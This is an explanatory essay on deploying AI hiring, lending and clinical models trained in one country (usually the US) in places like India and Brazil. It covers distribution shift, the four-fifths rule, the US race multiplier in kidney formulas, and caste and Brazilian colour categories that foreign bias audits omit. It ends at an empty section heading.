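# Using an AI model trained in one country under another country's law and social conditions

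## What a model carries from one country to another

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to help make decisions about people, and many buy those models from companies abroad. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. The provider is the company that builds the model. It gathers past examples, known as training data, and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model to make or inform decisions. The source country is the one whose data, law and norms shaped the model, and the target country is where the deployer uses it.

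Research on unfair models has mostly assumed that a model is trained and used in the same country, usually the United States. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) looked at the 138 papers that the field's main conference published in 2019 and 2020. Only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and only one discussed such a country in any depth.

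Suppose a US company sells employers a hiring score from a model trained on US applicants. The score estimates, from 0 to 100, how well a new applicant would do in the job. Each employer picks a threshold, say 60, and interviews only the applicants who reach it. The company then starts selling the score to employers in Mumbai and São Paulo. Other recruiters in both cities instead paste CVs and a job description into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the ten best candidates. The chatbot is a large language model, trained on a vast body of text and not built for recruitment.

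The company is invented, but British employers were already regularly using two US products, HireVue and Pymetrics, when *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) examined them. The paper relied on patents, white papers and marketing material, without access to the models, so it could show what the providers had designed for but not what happened to British applicants.

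### What travels with the model

A hiring score is based largely on learned associations between details of an application and some measure of success at work. HireVue, which scores video interviews, has given the example of a technical support job in which the top performers speak slowly. A model trained on those employees would favour slow speakers. It is unknown whether slow speech also goes with good support work in Mumbai, where the interview may be in an applicant's second or third language. Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, collected other associations that don't hold in India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance to own in Mumbai, but that in the countryside its owner is the richest person in town. US postcodes tend to be socially uniform, a legacy of segregation, whereas many Indian ones contain slums next to expensive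 houses. Such differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on are called distribution shift.

How much of this an employer imports depends on the product. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 providers of hiring assessments and found that eight built them from data on the client's own past and current employees. A large Mumbai bank that bought one of these would get mostly local patterns. A São Paulo firm with twenty staff has too few records for that, so it would more likely use a pre-built model and trust that the applicants it was trained on resemble the firm's own.

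Even the bank's custom model could come with a list of groups to test that was drawn up for another country. Pymetrics, which scores applicants on computer games, reported in its US patent that it had tested for differences by age, by gender and across eight racial categories: Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, Native American, White, other and mixed. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found neither social class nor disability in the examples or validation tests they could see. Official rules also encourage providers to use this short list. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in its rule on hiring tools (DCWP (2023)), requires an audit that compares selection rates across the race and sex categories of a federal form, the EEO-1. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, defines those categories, and its *EEO-1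 Component 1 Instruction Booklet for OMB Review and Public Comment* (2023) counts anyone with origins in the Indian subcontinent as "Asian". If an employer ran New York's audit on a thousand applicants in Mumbai, it could still compare selection rates by sex, but nearly all the applicants would be in the "Asian" category, leaving almost nothing to compare by race.

The provider has also tuned the score to pass a particular fairness test, and in the US that has usually meant the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from guidelines that the EEOC issued in 1978. An auditor divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, then divides the lowest of these selection rates by the highest. A result under 0.8 is a warning sign. If 300 of 600 White applicants reach the threshold of 60 (50%) and 72 of 200 Black applicants do (36%), the ratio is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72, and the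 provider has a problem. HireVue's published remedy is to find the features that cause the gap, remove them, retrain the model and test again until the gap closes. One of its patents goes further and writes the rule into the quantity that the training procedure minimises:

E = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + … + P

Here E(A), E(B) and so on are the model's errors for each protected group, and P is a penalty that is zero unless the model breaks the four-fifths rule. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues point out that HireVue published no validation of this scheme, so it may never have reached a product. It still shows that a provider can build one country's rule of thumb directly into a model. Neither procedure constrains the ratio between groups that the provider did not compare. The ratio could be at least 0.8 for every US category but 0.5 between Dalits, whom India's inherited caste hierarchy ranks lowest,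 and everyone else in Mumbai, and the audit report would not show that disparity.

In the sample studied by Raghavan and colleagues, every provider that made concrete claims about removing bias relied on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. Even in US law, the rule is only a first step, because an employer can still defend a test that fails it as job-related. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its guidelines, the source of the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final decision to rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026. A US provider may therefore keep applying the rule in products it sells abroad after its own government has rejected it.

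The chatbot's provider trained it to follow rules of conduct, such as refusing some requests, avoiding stereotypes and handling certain subjects with care, rather than tuning it to a selection rate. These rules reflect what the provider considers offensive or legally risky. A US provider has probably thought about a recruiter who asks for White candidates only. It may have given less thought to one who asks which surnames on a list suggest a suitable background, though in India a surname often reveals caste or religion. The recruiter's employer could add its own instructions about caste to every request, but Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) caution in their position paper *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that prompting has so far shown limited ability to change a model's biases.

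### What stays behind

A model moves to a new country without the population it was trained on or the habits that produced that population's records. Interviewees told Sambasivan and colleagues that Indian women often borrow phones, that male heads of household answer surveys on women's behalf, and that many people use several SIM cards or change numbers often. A hiring product that identifies applicants by phone number would be reasonable in Chicago but could merge two sisters in Mumbai who share a phone into one candidate.

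A model trained in another country also lacks categories for the groups that matter locally. In India, according to figures that Sambasivan and colleagues cite, Dalits make up 17% of the population, Adivasis (indigenous peoples) 8%, and the communities that the state classes as Other Backward Classes 40%. About two thirds of the population therefore belongs to categories that no US form contains.

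Law is the clearest example. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues compared the two US hiring products with British law and found that it has no four-fifths rule or other fixed ratio. A British tribunal considers whether a practice puts workers who share a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment) at a particular disadvantage compared with workers who do not share it. It then considers whether the practice is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues doubted that anyone could code proportionality into a hiring tool. European data protection law, which Britain shared, also gave applicants rights over automated decisions that US federal law did not. Brazil has a similar statute, the LGPD, and there is no particular reason to expect a score designed for the US market to comply with it.

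The legal pressure that made a US provider careful does not travel with its model, and neither do the courts, regulators and complaint channels behind it. Raghavan and colleagues say US providers focus on the four-fifths rule because US employers are legally responsible for their hiring and want to avoid lawsuits. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding anyone to account when automated hiring goes wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues list other supports that people working on fairness in the US take for granted, including public datasets, freedom of information laws, companies that respond to reports of bias and a press that investigates them. Their interviewees, experts who work with marginalised communities, saw recourse in India as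 close to non-existent. These are perceptions from about 2020, but they identify a gap that testing the score in the US would never expose.

### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named this problem the "portability trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. The term, still in use, means the failure to understand that an algorithmic solution designed for one social setting may mislead, give wrong results or do harm in another.

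The argument begins with computer science, where programmers learn to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning makes such code easy to write because it sorts problems by type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no classification, so one algorithm can serve for all of them. Researchers who wanted fairer models took the same approach, writing a definition of fairness as a module that they could attach to any classifier. But every such definition rests on assumptions about the society in question, for instance that the recorded data are close enough to the facts that matter, or that groups are broadly alike in the relevant ability. These assumptions hold only in some places. A designer can choose the right ones for one setting and model how its managers and courts behave, but cannot then simply move the system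 elsewhere, because it has been fitted to that setting.

Selbst and colleagues add that even two court jurisdictions can have local concerns too different for a model to be transferred between them. They also doubt that statistical methods for moving models, such as transfer learning, can account for these differences, because the methods represent a new setting only as a change in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. A statistician can correct the hiring score for the different degrees that Mumbai applicants hold, but that correction doesn't include an applicant's right to demand a review.

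One illustration comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how a village might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

This argument is conceptual, and Selbst and colleagues report no experiment in which a fair model became unfair when used in another country. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) offers some practical support, citing evidence that practitioners found it hard to adapt off-the-shelf fairness toolkits to their own models. This shows that fairness methods are hard to transfer, but not that transferring them causes harm.

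An engineer might object that people reuse all software. Developers don't write a new spreadsheet program for Brazil, and they couldn't build large systems without using components whose inner workings they don't know. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work by Widder (2022) and a co-author, modular design manages complexity but hides both where a component's data came from and where others will use it, so developers feel less responsible for either. The same is true of much ordinary software, so this does not fully answer the objection.

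Errors in the hiring score are harder to detect than errors in a payroll program. A payroll program that uses US tax rates in São Paulo produces wrong figures on the first payday, and anyone can look up the correct ones. The hiring model can give an applicant in Mumbai a 57 just as it would an applicant in Chicago, and nothing in the output shows whether the score is wrong. If the employer rejects the applicant, it never learns how that person would have performed, a problem Raghavan and colleagues note in hiring data generally. Labeling the product "fair" makes this worse, because buyers may assume that someone has already checked it.

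The objection still has some force. Raghavan and colleagues note that pooling data from several companies or places can make a model more stable than a small local sample would, but less closely fitted to any one of them. And a model built in Mumbai on a bank's own records could reproduce decades of caste preference in that bank's hiring. A foreign model can therefore do harm that its foreign origin did not cause. Transfer failure is best defined narrowly, as a harm in the target country that a comparable model built on good local data would not have caused.

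### The options

An employer in Mumbai or São Paulo that is considering the score or the chatbot has six courses open to it.

- Use as is: the employer runs the foreign model unchanged and without any local check.
- Local evaluation: the employer, the provider or an outside auditor tests the unchanged model on people, cases and rules of the target country.
- Recalibration: someone corrects the model's scores or the decision threshold with local data, without retraining the model.
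- Local fine-tuning: someone trains the existing model further on data from the target country.
- A locally built model: a provider trains a new model on data from the target country.
- No deployment: the employer makes the decision without a model.

Sambasivan and colleagues warn that in India, localising only a model's fairness can be "window dressing", because an applicant rejected by a well-adjusted score may still have nowhere to complain. Engineers also tend not to consider the option of deploying nothing. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap. People who start from a technology and improve it step by step never decide whether to build it at all. They advise strong resistance to a new system where the setting is too complex to model properly, and Barcomb and colleagues want evaluation methods that leave communities free to refuse a system.

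## How a change of population breaks predictions

The choice among these courses depends on how the two countries differ, because some differences are much easier to correct than others. To separate these differences, let x stand for a model's inputs, everything it receives about a person, and y for the outcome it predicts, such as whether an applicant would do well in the job. P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is in a population. P(y) is the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome. P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome among people with a given set of inputs, which is what a scoring model estimates.

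### Kinds of shift

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between the source and target countries, but the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(y|x), does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, applicants in Mumbai might be younger on average than applicants in Chicago, while a 25-year-old with a given CV would do equally well in either city. The model's estimate for any one person should still be right, provided the training data included enough similar people, but its overall performance can fall. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients, measured by the c-statistic. This is the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).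 The median c-statistic fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on the new patients. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

In other cases, called label shift or prior probability shift, the base rate P(y) changes but P(x|y), the pattern of inputs among people who share an outcome, does not. For example, a disease may be rarer in one country while the patients who have it show the same symptoms. Base rates can differ greatly even between clinics that do similar work. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, which Van Calster and colleagues also cite, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres.

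The most damaging change is in P(y|x) itself, often called concept shift, meaning that people with identical inputs have different chances of the outcome in the two countries. For instance, slow speech might be linked to good support work in Chicago but not in Mumbai. No one can detect this from the inputs alone; they also need local outcomes, such as how well slow speakers did the job after they were hired.

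These categories overlap. If the base rate changes while P(x|y) stays fixed, P(y|x) also changes, because a patient with a given symptom is less likely to have the disease where the disease is rarer. The size of this change follows from the old and new base rates, so a simple correction exists.

### When the same field records something else

A field can also have the same name and format in both countries' records but record different facts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, with a model that detected hip fractures from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures matched on patient traits and on hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the c-statistic fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied on traces that the machine and hospital routine leave in an X-ray, which could mean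 something else in another hospital.

India's shared phones and mixed-income postcodes are examples of how a change of population breaks predictions. Sambasivan and colleagues heard several more from their interviewees. Drivers for ride-hailing apps sometimes cancel a trip in the app and then carry the passenger for cash, so the data record a cancellation even though the journey took place. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of intersex and transgender people, may live together in one home, and a model designed around family households can treat their shared address as a sign of fraud. Apps that score neighbourhoods for women's safety depend on users' reports. Interviewees thought most of these users were middle class and tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, in which case the danger ratings partly reflect prejudice.

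One researcher had found women borrowing in the names of male relatives, and repaying the loans, because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. This is harder to fix than the other cases, because a lender could retrain a foreign model on thousands of Indian repayment records and still credit the women's good repayment to men. More local data would not help until someone found out who had actually borrowed and repaid each loan. Interviews cannot establish how common any of these practices are, but they do help a deployer identify which data fields to check before assuming they mean the same thing as in the country where the model was trained.

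### When the base rate changes

Suppose the US hiring score has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning 80% of the applicants who would do well reach the threshold. Its specificity is 90%, meaning 90% of those who would not do well fall below it. Of 1,000 applicants in Chicago, 200 (20%) would do well. The score flags 160 of them for interview, along with 80 of the 800 others. So 160 of the 240 flagged applicants, or 67%, would do well.

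In Mumbai the same advertisement draws many more unsuitable applicants, and only 50 in 1,000 (5%) would do well. The model recommends 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so only 40 of its 135 recommendations (about 30%) are right. It is as good as before at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, but most of the people it recommends are now unsuitable.

The scores themselves are also wrong as probabilities. If a score of 0.50 meant an even chance of success in Chicago, it means much less in Mumbai. The correction works on odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence:

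target odds = source odds × (target base-rate odds ÷ source base-rate odds)

A score of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1. The base-rate odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 in Mumbai and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 in Chicago. The corrected odds are therefore 1 × 0.053 / 0.25 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 0.17. An applicant in Mumbai would need a score of about 0.83 to have a corrected probability of 0.50.

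This correction is valid only if P(x|y) is unchanged. Suitable applicants in Mumbai must have the same distribution of inputs as suitable applicants in Chicago, and the same must be true of unsuitable applicants. This is most plausible where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. There is less reason to expect it in hiring, where inputs such as skills and experience mostly produce the outcome, good work. The correction also requires that the original scores were accurate as probabilities and that someone knows or can estimate the new base rate.

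Applying the correction when P(y|x) has not changed makes the scores less accurate. If the base rate in Mumbai is 5% only because fewer applicants there have relevant experience, and experience predicts success equally well in both cities, then P(y|x) is the same in both. A score of 0.50 still means an even chance, and the correction would wrongly cut it to 0.17. The employer would see the base rate fall from 20% to 5% whether or not P(y|x) had changed, so the employer cannot tell from the base rate alone whether to correct the scores.

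Real moves between countries produce large errors of this kind, in both directions. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the researchers' 95% range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known in advance whether its estimates would be too high or too low. How well the model ranked patients also varied, with an average c-statistic of 0.77 and a range of 0.63 to 0.87. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a change of place usually reduces the accuracy of risk estimates more than it affects the ranking.

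### Why equal error rates need not carry over

A provider may have worked to make its model fair in the country where it was trained. One common standard, equalized odds, requires the model to have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the model wrongly flags (10% in the example above). Other standards compare selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, or the share of flags that are correct.

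A new base rate affects these standards differently. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that error rates that are equal across groups stay equal when the base rate changes, even if it changes more in one group than another, as long as P(x|y) stays the same within each group. Selection rates and the share of flags that are correct generally do not stay equal. The table below extends the hiring example to two groups that are alike in the source country. In the target country, group B has had less access to training, and only 5% of its applicants would do well.

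| | Source country, both groups | Target country, group A | Target country, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Applicants flagged for interview | 24% | 24% | 13.5% |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 67% | 30% |

The ratio of selection rates has fallen from 1.0 in the source country to 13.5 / 24 = 0.56, far below four fifths, although the model is unchanged and its error rates are still equal. Asiaee and Aryan show that a classifier better than chance can keep selection rates equal under two different sets of base rates only by coincidence. In their simulations, the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points as the base rates moved, while the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 points. For their tests on real datasets, they resampled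 the records so that P(x|y) stayed fixed within each group. The results therefore confirm the algebra, but they are not evidence that P(x|y) stays fixed between two actual populations.

A model's error rates can be equal for two groups in one country and unequal in another, because the makeup of the groups often differs between countries. Suppose a hiring model flags for interview 90% of suitable applicants who have a university degree but only 50% of those who don't. In the US, three quarters of the suitable applicants in each group have degrees, so the model's sensitivity is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% for both. In the target country, the proportion is the same for group A, but only a quarter of group B's suitable applicants have degrees. Sensitivity for group B drops to 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, so its suitable applicants miss out on an interview twice as often as group A's. The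 model still treats graduates and non-graduates as it did in the US, but its error rates were equal there because the two groups had similar proportions of graduates among their suitable applicants.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs had a much larger accuracy gap between age groups in Colombia than in the US. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on other US cases and on 1,843 from Colombia. They counted a diagnosis as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. On the US cases, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points, so a reviewer could reasonably have called the model fair. In Colombia the largest difference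 was 12.86 points.

To find out why, they tested separately whether the patients, the conditions and the images had changed, and all three had. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US data. The frequency of some conditions differed even among people of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, the US data contained more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian data more actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage. The photographs also differed, even after allowing for age, sex and diagnosis. When all three change at once, no standard of fairness is guaranteed to hold, and the odds correction isn't valid either.

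Adjusting a model to be fairer in the population it was trained on can make it less fair in another. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with a second model, which predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on a Boston hospital's general units and moved it to the same hospital's heart units. A standard adjustment for equalized odds cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units. In the heart units, the gap was 11.4 points with the adjustment and roughly 7 without it. One likely reason is that the model had been less accurate than average for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but more accurate than average for them in the heart units, so an adjustment fitted to the first pattern of errors could widen the gap in the second. This happened within a single hospital, where the law, language and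 record system were the same.

Adding data on under-represented groups is no more dependable. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, used records from Boston or from Stanford to build models that predict which patients with heart failure will die in hospital, and tested them on 37,008 later hospital stays at Stanford. Asian patients made up about 2% of the Boston stays and 15% of the test stays. To compensate, they gave smaller groups more weight in training, repeated those groups' records or generated synthetic patients. None of these methods consistently improved the ranking of patients within groups, and some made it worse. The share of deaths the model caught rose by up to 15 points in a few groups, but these gains depended on the type of model and the threshold.

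In the same study, an older US formula for this task, still in use, was right about 93–96% of patients at Stanford but did not identify a single death. Only about one patient in twenty died, so a formula that predicted survival for everybody would be about 95% accurate. If a foreign provider reports only that a model is 95% accurate, the deployer can't tell whether it identifies any of the patients who will die.

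### The "Black" multiplier in kidney formulas

Most commercial models are secret or too complicated for anyone to point to the assumption that failed abroad. Kidney medicine offers a clearer case, because the model is a short public formula. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it means injecting a tracer and taking blood for several hours. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. In 2009 a US research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), published what became the preferred formula for adults. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

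GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 58-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 has an estimated GFR of 55.0 if he is not Black and 63.7 if he is. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays below 60, so the same blood test suggests disease only if he is not Black.

According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the group fitted its formula to data from 9,254 people in ten studies, and race was one of the variables that improved the prediction. Black Americans in such studies had a higher measured GFR, on average, than other Americans with the same creatinine. The multiplier, 1.159, estimates how P(y|x) differs by race in the United States. Researchers elsewhere often adopted the multiplier along with the rest of the formula. In *Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda*, Fabian, Kalyesubula and colleagues (2022)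 reviewed a decade of African research and found that 39 of the 94 studies using the 2009 formula had applied the US multiplier.

To use the US CKD-EPI formula, which estimates kidney filtration rate (GFR) and applies a multiplier for Black patients, a doctor in Brazil must first decide who counts as Black. The formula has two categories, but Brazilian surveys distinguish black people from brown or mixed-race people, and the second group is often larger. Rocha, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, combined the two groups. They measured GFR with a tracer in 100 kidney patients at a university hospital in the state of Rio de Janeiro, 61 of them black or mixed-race. Among those 61, the average measured GFR was 49.8 mL/min/1.73 m². The formula's average estimate was 50.4 without the multiplier and 58.4 with it. The share of estimates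 within 30% of the measured value was 75.4% without the multiplier and 67.2% with it. Those shares differ by only five patients, so the error in the average is the stronger evidence.

A much larger Brazilian study, *Validation of equations to estimate kidney function* (Almeida, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. It analysed 12,813 current and retired public employees, applying the multiplier first to black participants only, then to black and brown participants. Both times, the multiplier made the estimates agree less well with the reference, and the paper concludes that it is unnecessary. The reference was creatinine clearance, calculated from 12 hours of urine, which tends to be higher than true GFR. Average clearance was 100.5, while the formula gave an average of 82.1 without the multiplier and more with it, so the multiplier looks like an improvement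 if only the averages are compared. A better argument against it is that clearance did not differ significantly between racial groups among the 3,896 people with a clearance below 90, the range where the estimate could affect a diagnosis, so there was no significant difference for the multiplier to correct.

African studies that used a tracer found larger errors. Bukabau, Sumaili and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults*, tested 93 people in Kinshasa. The formula overestimated GFR by an average of 17.2 with the multiplier and 2.3 without it. Leaving the multiplier out raised the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value from 73.1% to 81.7%, which just missed statistical significance, and the share within 10% from 20.4% to 51.6%, which was clearly significant. *Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected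 Adults in Kenya* also reports better estimates without the multiplier. The size of the true difference in creatinine seems to depend on where people live. Rocha and colleagues cite a European study in which people of African descent had creatinine 8% higher than white people with the same measured GFR, which would justify a smaller multiplier than the American one. Diet, muscle mass and living conditions are possible explanations, but nobody has settled which of them matter.

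An overestimate can make a patient wait longer for a specialist or a transplant, because their kidneys appear healthier than they are. That concern led two US bodies, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, to recommend in 2021 that laboratories switch at once to a new CKD-EPI formula without race. The CKD-EPI group had refitted the whole equation rather than just deleting the race multiplier. The result is a compromise between two groups of Americans, and *Application of the European Kidney Function Consortium Equation* reports that it underestimates GFR in Black people and overestimates it in others. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that all the Black participants in the data used to develop the new formula were African American, whereas a rival European formula drew on Black people in France, Ivory Coast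 and Congo.

Other countries therefore had no particular reason to copy the American solution. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories continued to support the 2009 formula without the values for Black patients. That version also worked well in Rio de Janeiro and Kinshasa. The European formula, in turn, still needs validation in the United States, especially among Black patients, according to *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (Ilori, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

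Removing the multiplier did not solve the problem everywhere. Fabian and colleagues measured GFR in 2,578 people in Malawi, South Africa and Uganda and found that every creatinine formula overestimated it, including the 2021 version. More than twice as many people had a measured GFR below 60 as had a creatinine estimate below 60. The researchers then fitted a new creatinine formula to their own data, and it did no better than the existing ones. The error that the US multiplier added was a transfer failure, since leaving the multiplier out would have avoided it. But the formula built on local data shared much of the remaining error, so that part was not a transfer failure. Estimates from cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, were more accurate, so these patients needed a better blood test.

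## Groups that US and European bias tests leave out

Doctors in Brazil who used the American kidney formula first had to decide who counted as Black. Testing a hiring score or a chatbot for bias similarly requires a list of groups and a way to tell who belongs to each. A list from the US or Europe can fail abroad for three reasons. It may omit some groups, and it usually omits castes. It may use a name that means something different locally, as "Black" does in Brazil. Or it may contain the right groups, but the tester may use the wrong details to identify their members, because a surname, a postcode or a language indicates different things in different countries.

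### Caste

Caste is a ranking of social groups in South Asia. People belong to their parents' caste and usually marry within it, and each caste traditionally had its own kind of work. The classical scheme has four broad ranks, or *varnas*: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom the higher castes treated as "untouchable", stood below all four, and Adivasis stood outside the scheme. In practice most Indians identify with a *jati*, one of more than 3,000 smaller castes and sub-castes. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) write in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that caste is also common among Indians who are not Hindu.

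Marriage within castes keeps them separate. In *Sima Alunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5% of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. They also warn against treating caste as a kind of race. A Brahmin and a Dalit from the same village may share a language, a religion and a skin colour, but their neighbours would immediately know which caste each belongs to.

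The Indian government sorts castes into four legal categories: Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes (Adivasis), Other Backward Classes, and General (everyone else). These categories determine who qualifies for reservation, the constitutional system that sets aside places in public jobs, education and legislatures. Their sizes are uncertain. Seth and colleagues put Scheduled Castes at 25% of the population and Other Backward Classes at 35%, while Sambasivan and colleagues cite 17% for Dalits and 40% for Other Backward Classes.

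One reason for the uncertainty is that since 1931, India's census has counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but no other castes. The government plans to count all castes in the coming census, but people disagree about whether to record the answers as free text. A national survey in 2011 let people state their caste in their own words and collected about 4.6 million different names, because people also gave clans, surnames and variant spellings. A fixed list would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide in advance which names belong to the same caste.

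A bias tester has to make the same choice on a smaller scale. The four legal categories are large enough to give reliable selection rates, but they can hide a gap between two castes in the same category. If the tester compares individual *jatis* instead, most employers will have too few applicants from each one to give reliable rates.

### Black, *preta* and *parda*

Brazil's census asks people for their "colour or race" and offers five answers: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (indigenous). In 2022 about 45% of the population chose *parda*, 43% *branca* and 10% *preta*. The government and many researchers combine *preta* and *parda* into one group, *negra*, which makes up more than half the population.

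None of Brazil's racial categories is the same as "Black" in the United States. Americans have traditionally classified people by descent, so someone with one Black grandparent was Black. Brazilians go more by appearance, so two siblings can report different categories. Many people who call themselves *parda* would count as Black in the United States, but others have mostly indigenous and European ancestors and would not.

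A product can pass or fail an audit on the same results, depending on how the auditor translates "Black." Suppose 1,000 people in São Paulo apply for jobs through the US hiring score: 450 white, 450 *parda* and 100 *preta*. The score selects 225 of the white applicants (50%), 189 of the *parda* applicants (42%) and 34 of the *preta* applicants (34%). If the auditor translates "Black" as *preta*, the ratio of selection rates is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68, well below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor translates it as *negra*, which covers both *parda* and *preta* applicants, the selection rate is 223 of 550 (40.5%) and the ratio is 0.81, which passes.

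Testing a chatbot with an English prompt that mentions a Black applicant reveals little about how it treats *preta* and *parda* applicants in Portuguese, so a Brazilian test would have to vary those two words separately. Swapping surnames, a natural method in India, would not work well in Brazil because Brazilians of every colour have surnames such as Silva and Santos.

### What gives a person's group away

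A surname is a proxy, a feature that reveals a protected characteristic without naming it. Deleting caste from the data does not stop a model from using it if proxies remain, and a provider can only look for proxies it knows about.

The Google Research study of India by Sambasivan and colleagues lists groups that these tests leave out. Its 36 interviewees were 11 computer scientists, nine activists, six specialists in law and public policy, five scholars of science and technology, and five economists, sociologists and journalists. All had worked for 10 to 30 years with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 lived in India. The interviews, of about an hour each, covered discrimination, stereotypes, data and law. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, then added published statistics, news reports and policy documents. The table below gives the proxies the researchers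 identified.

| Characteristic | Details that can reveal it in India |
|---|---|
| Caste | Surname, skin tone, occupation, neighbourhood, language |
| Religion | Name, neighbourhood, spending, work, language, clothing |
| Gender | Name, type of work, how far the person travels from home |
| Class | Languages spoken and written, mother tongue, literacy, type of phone, rural or urban home |
| Disability | Facial features, speech, body shape and movement, assistive devices |
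| Gender identity and sexual orientation | Stated gender, name |
| Ethnicity, mainly of people from the north-east | Skin tone, facial features, mother tongue, home state, name |

A US auditor would recognise most of the first column but could misread much of the second. Spending on beef or pork can reveal religion or caste, as can a traditional occupation such as butchery or manual scavenging (removing human excrement by hand, which continues in India despite a ban). Only about 10% of Indians understand English, so fluent English in a job application is a sign of class and sometimes caste. Skin tone, which US researchers often use to test for racial bias, corresponds less closely to social groups in India than in the US.

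Some proxies are hard to recognise even for someone who knows the country. Popular lending apps in India treated phoning one's parents daily, having more than 58 contacts or playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. None of these signs is explicitly about gender or class, but interviewees thought the designers of lending models had a middle-class man in mind.

The table lists details that experts think are worth checking. An auditor would need local data to find out how accurately each one predicts a person's group. Scoring models have to learn these links from the records of applicants or borrowers, but a general-purpose language model may already have learned them from its training text, where certain surnames often appear beside certain jobs. Researchers have therefore begun to test language models on Indian groups directly.

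### Pay advice for 87 identities

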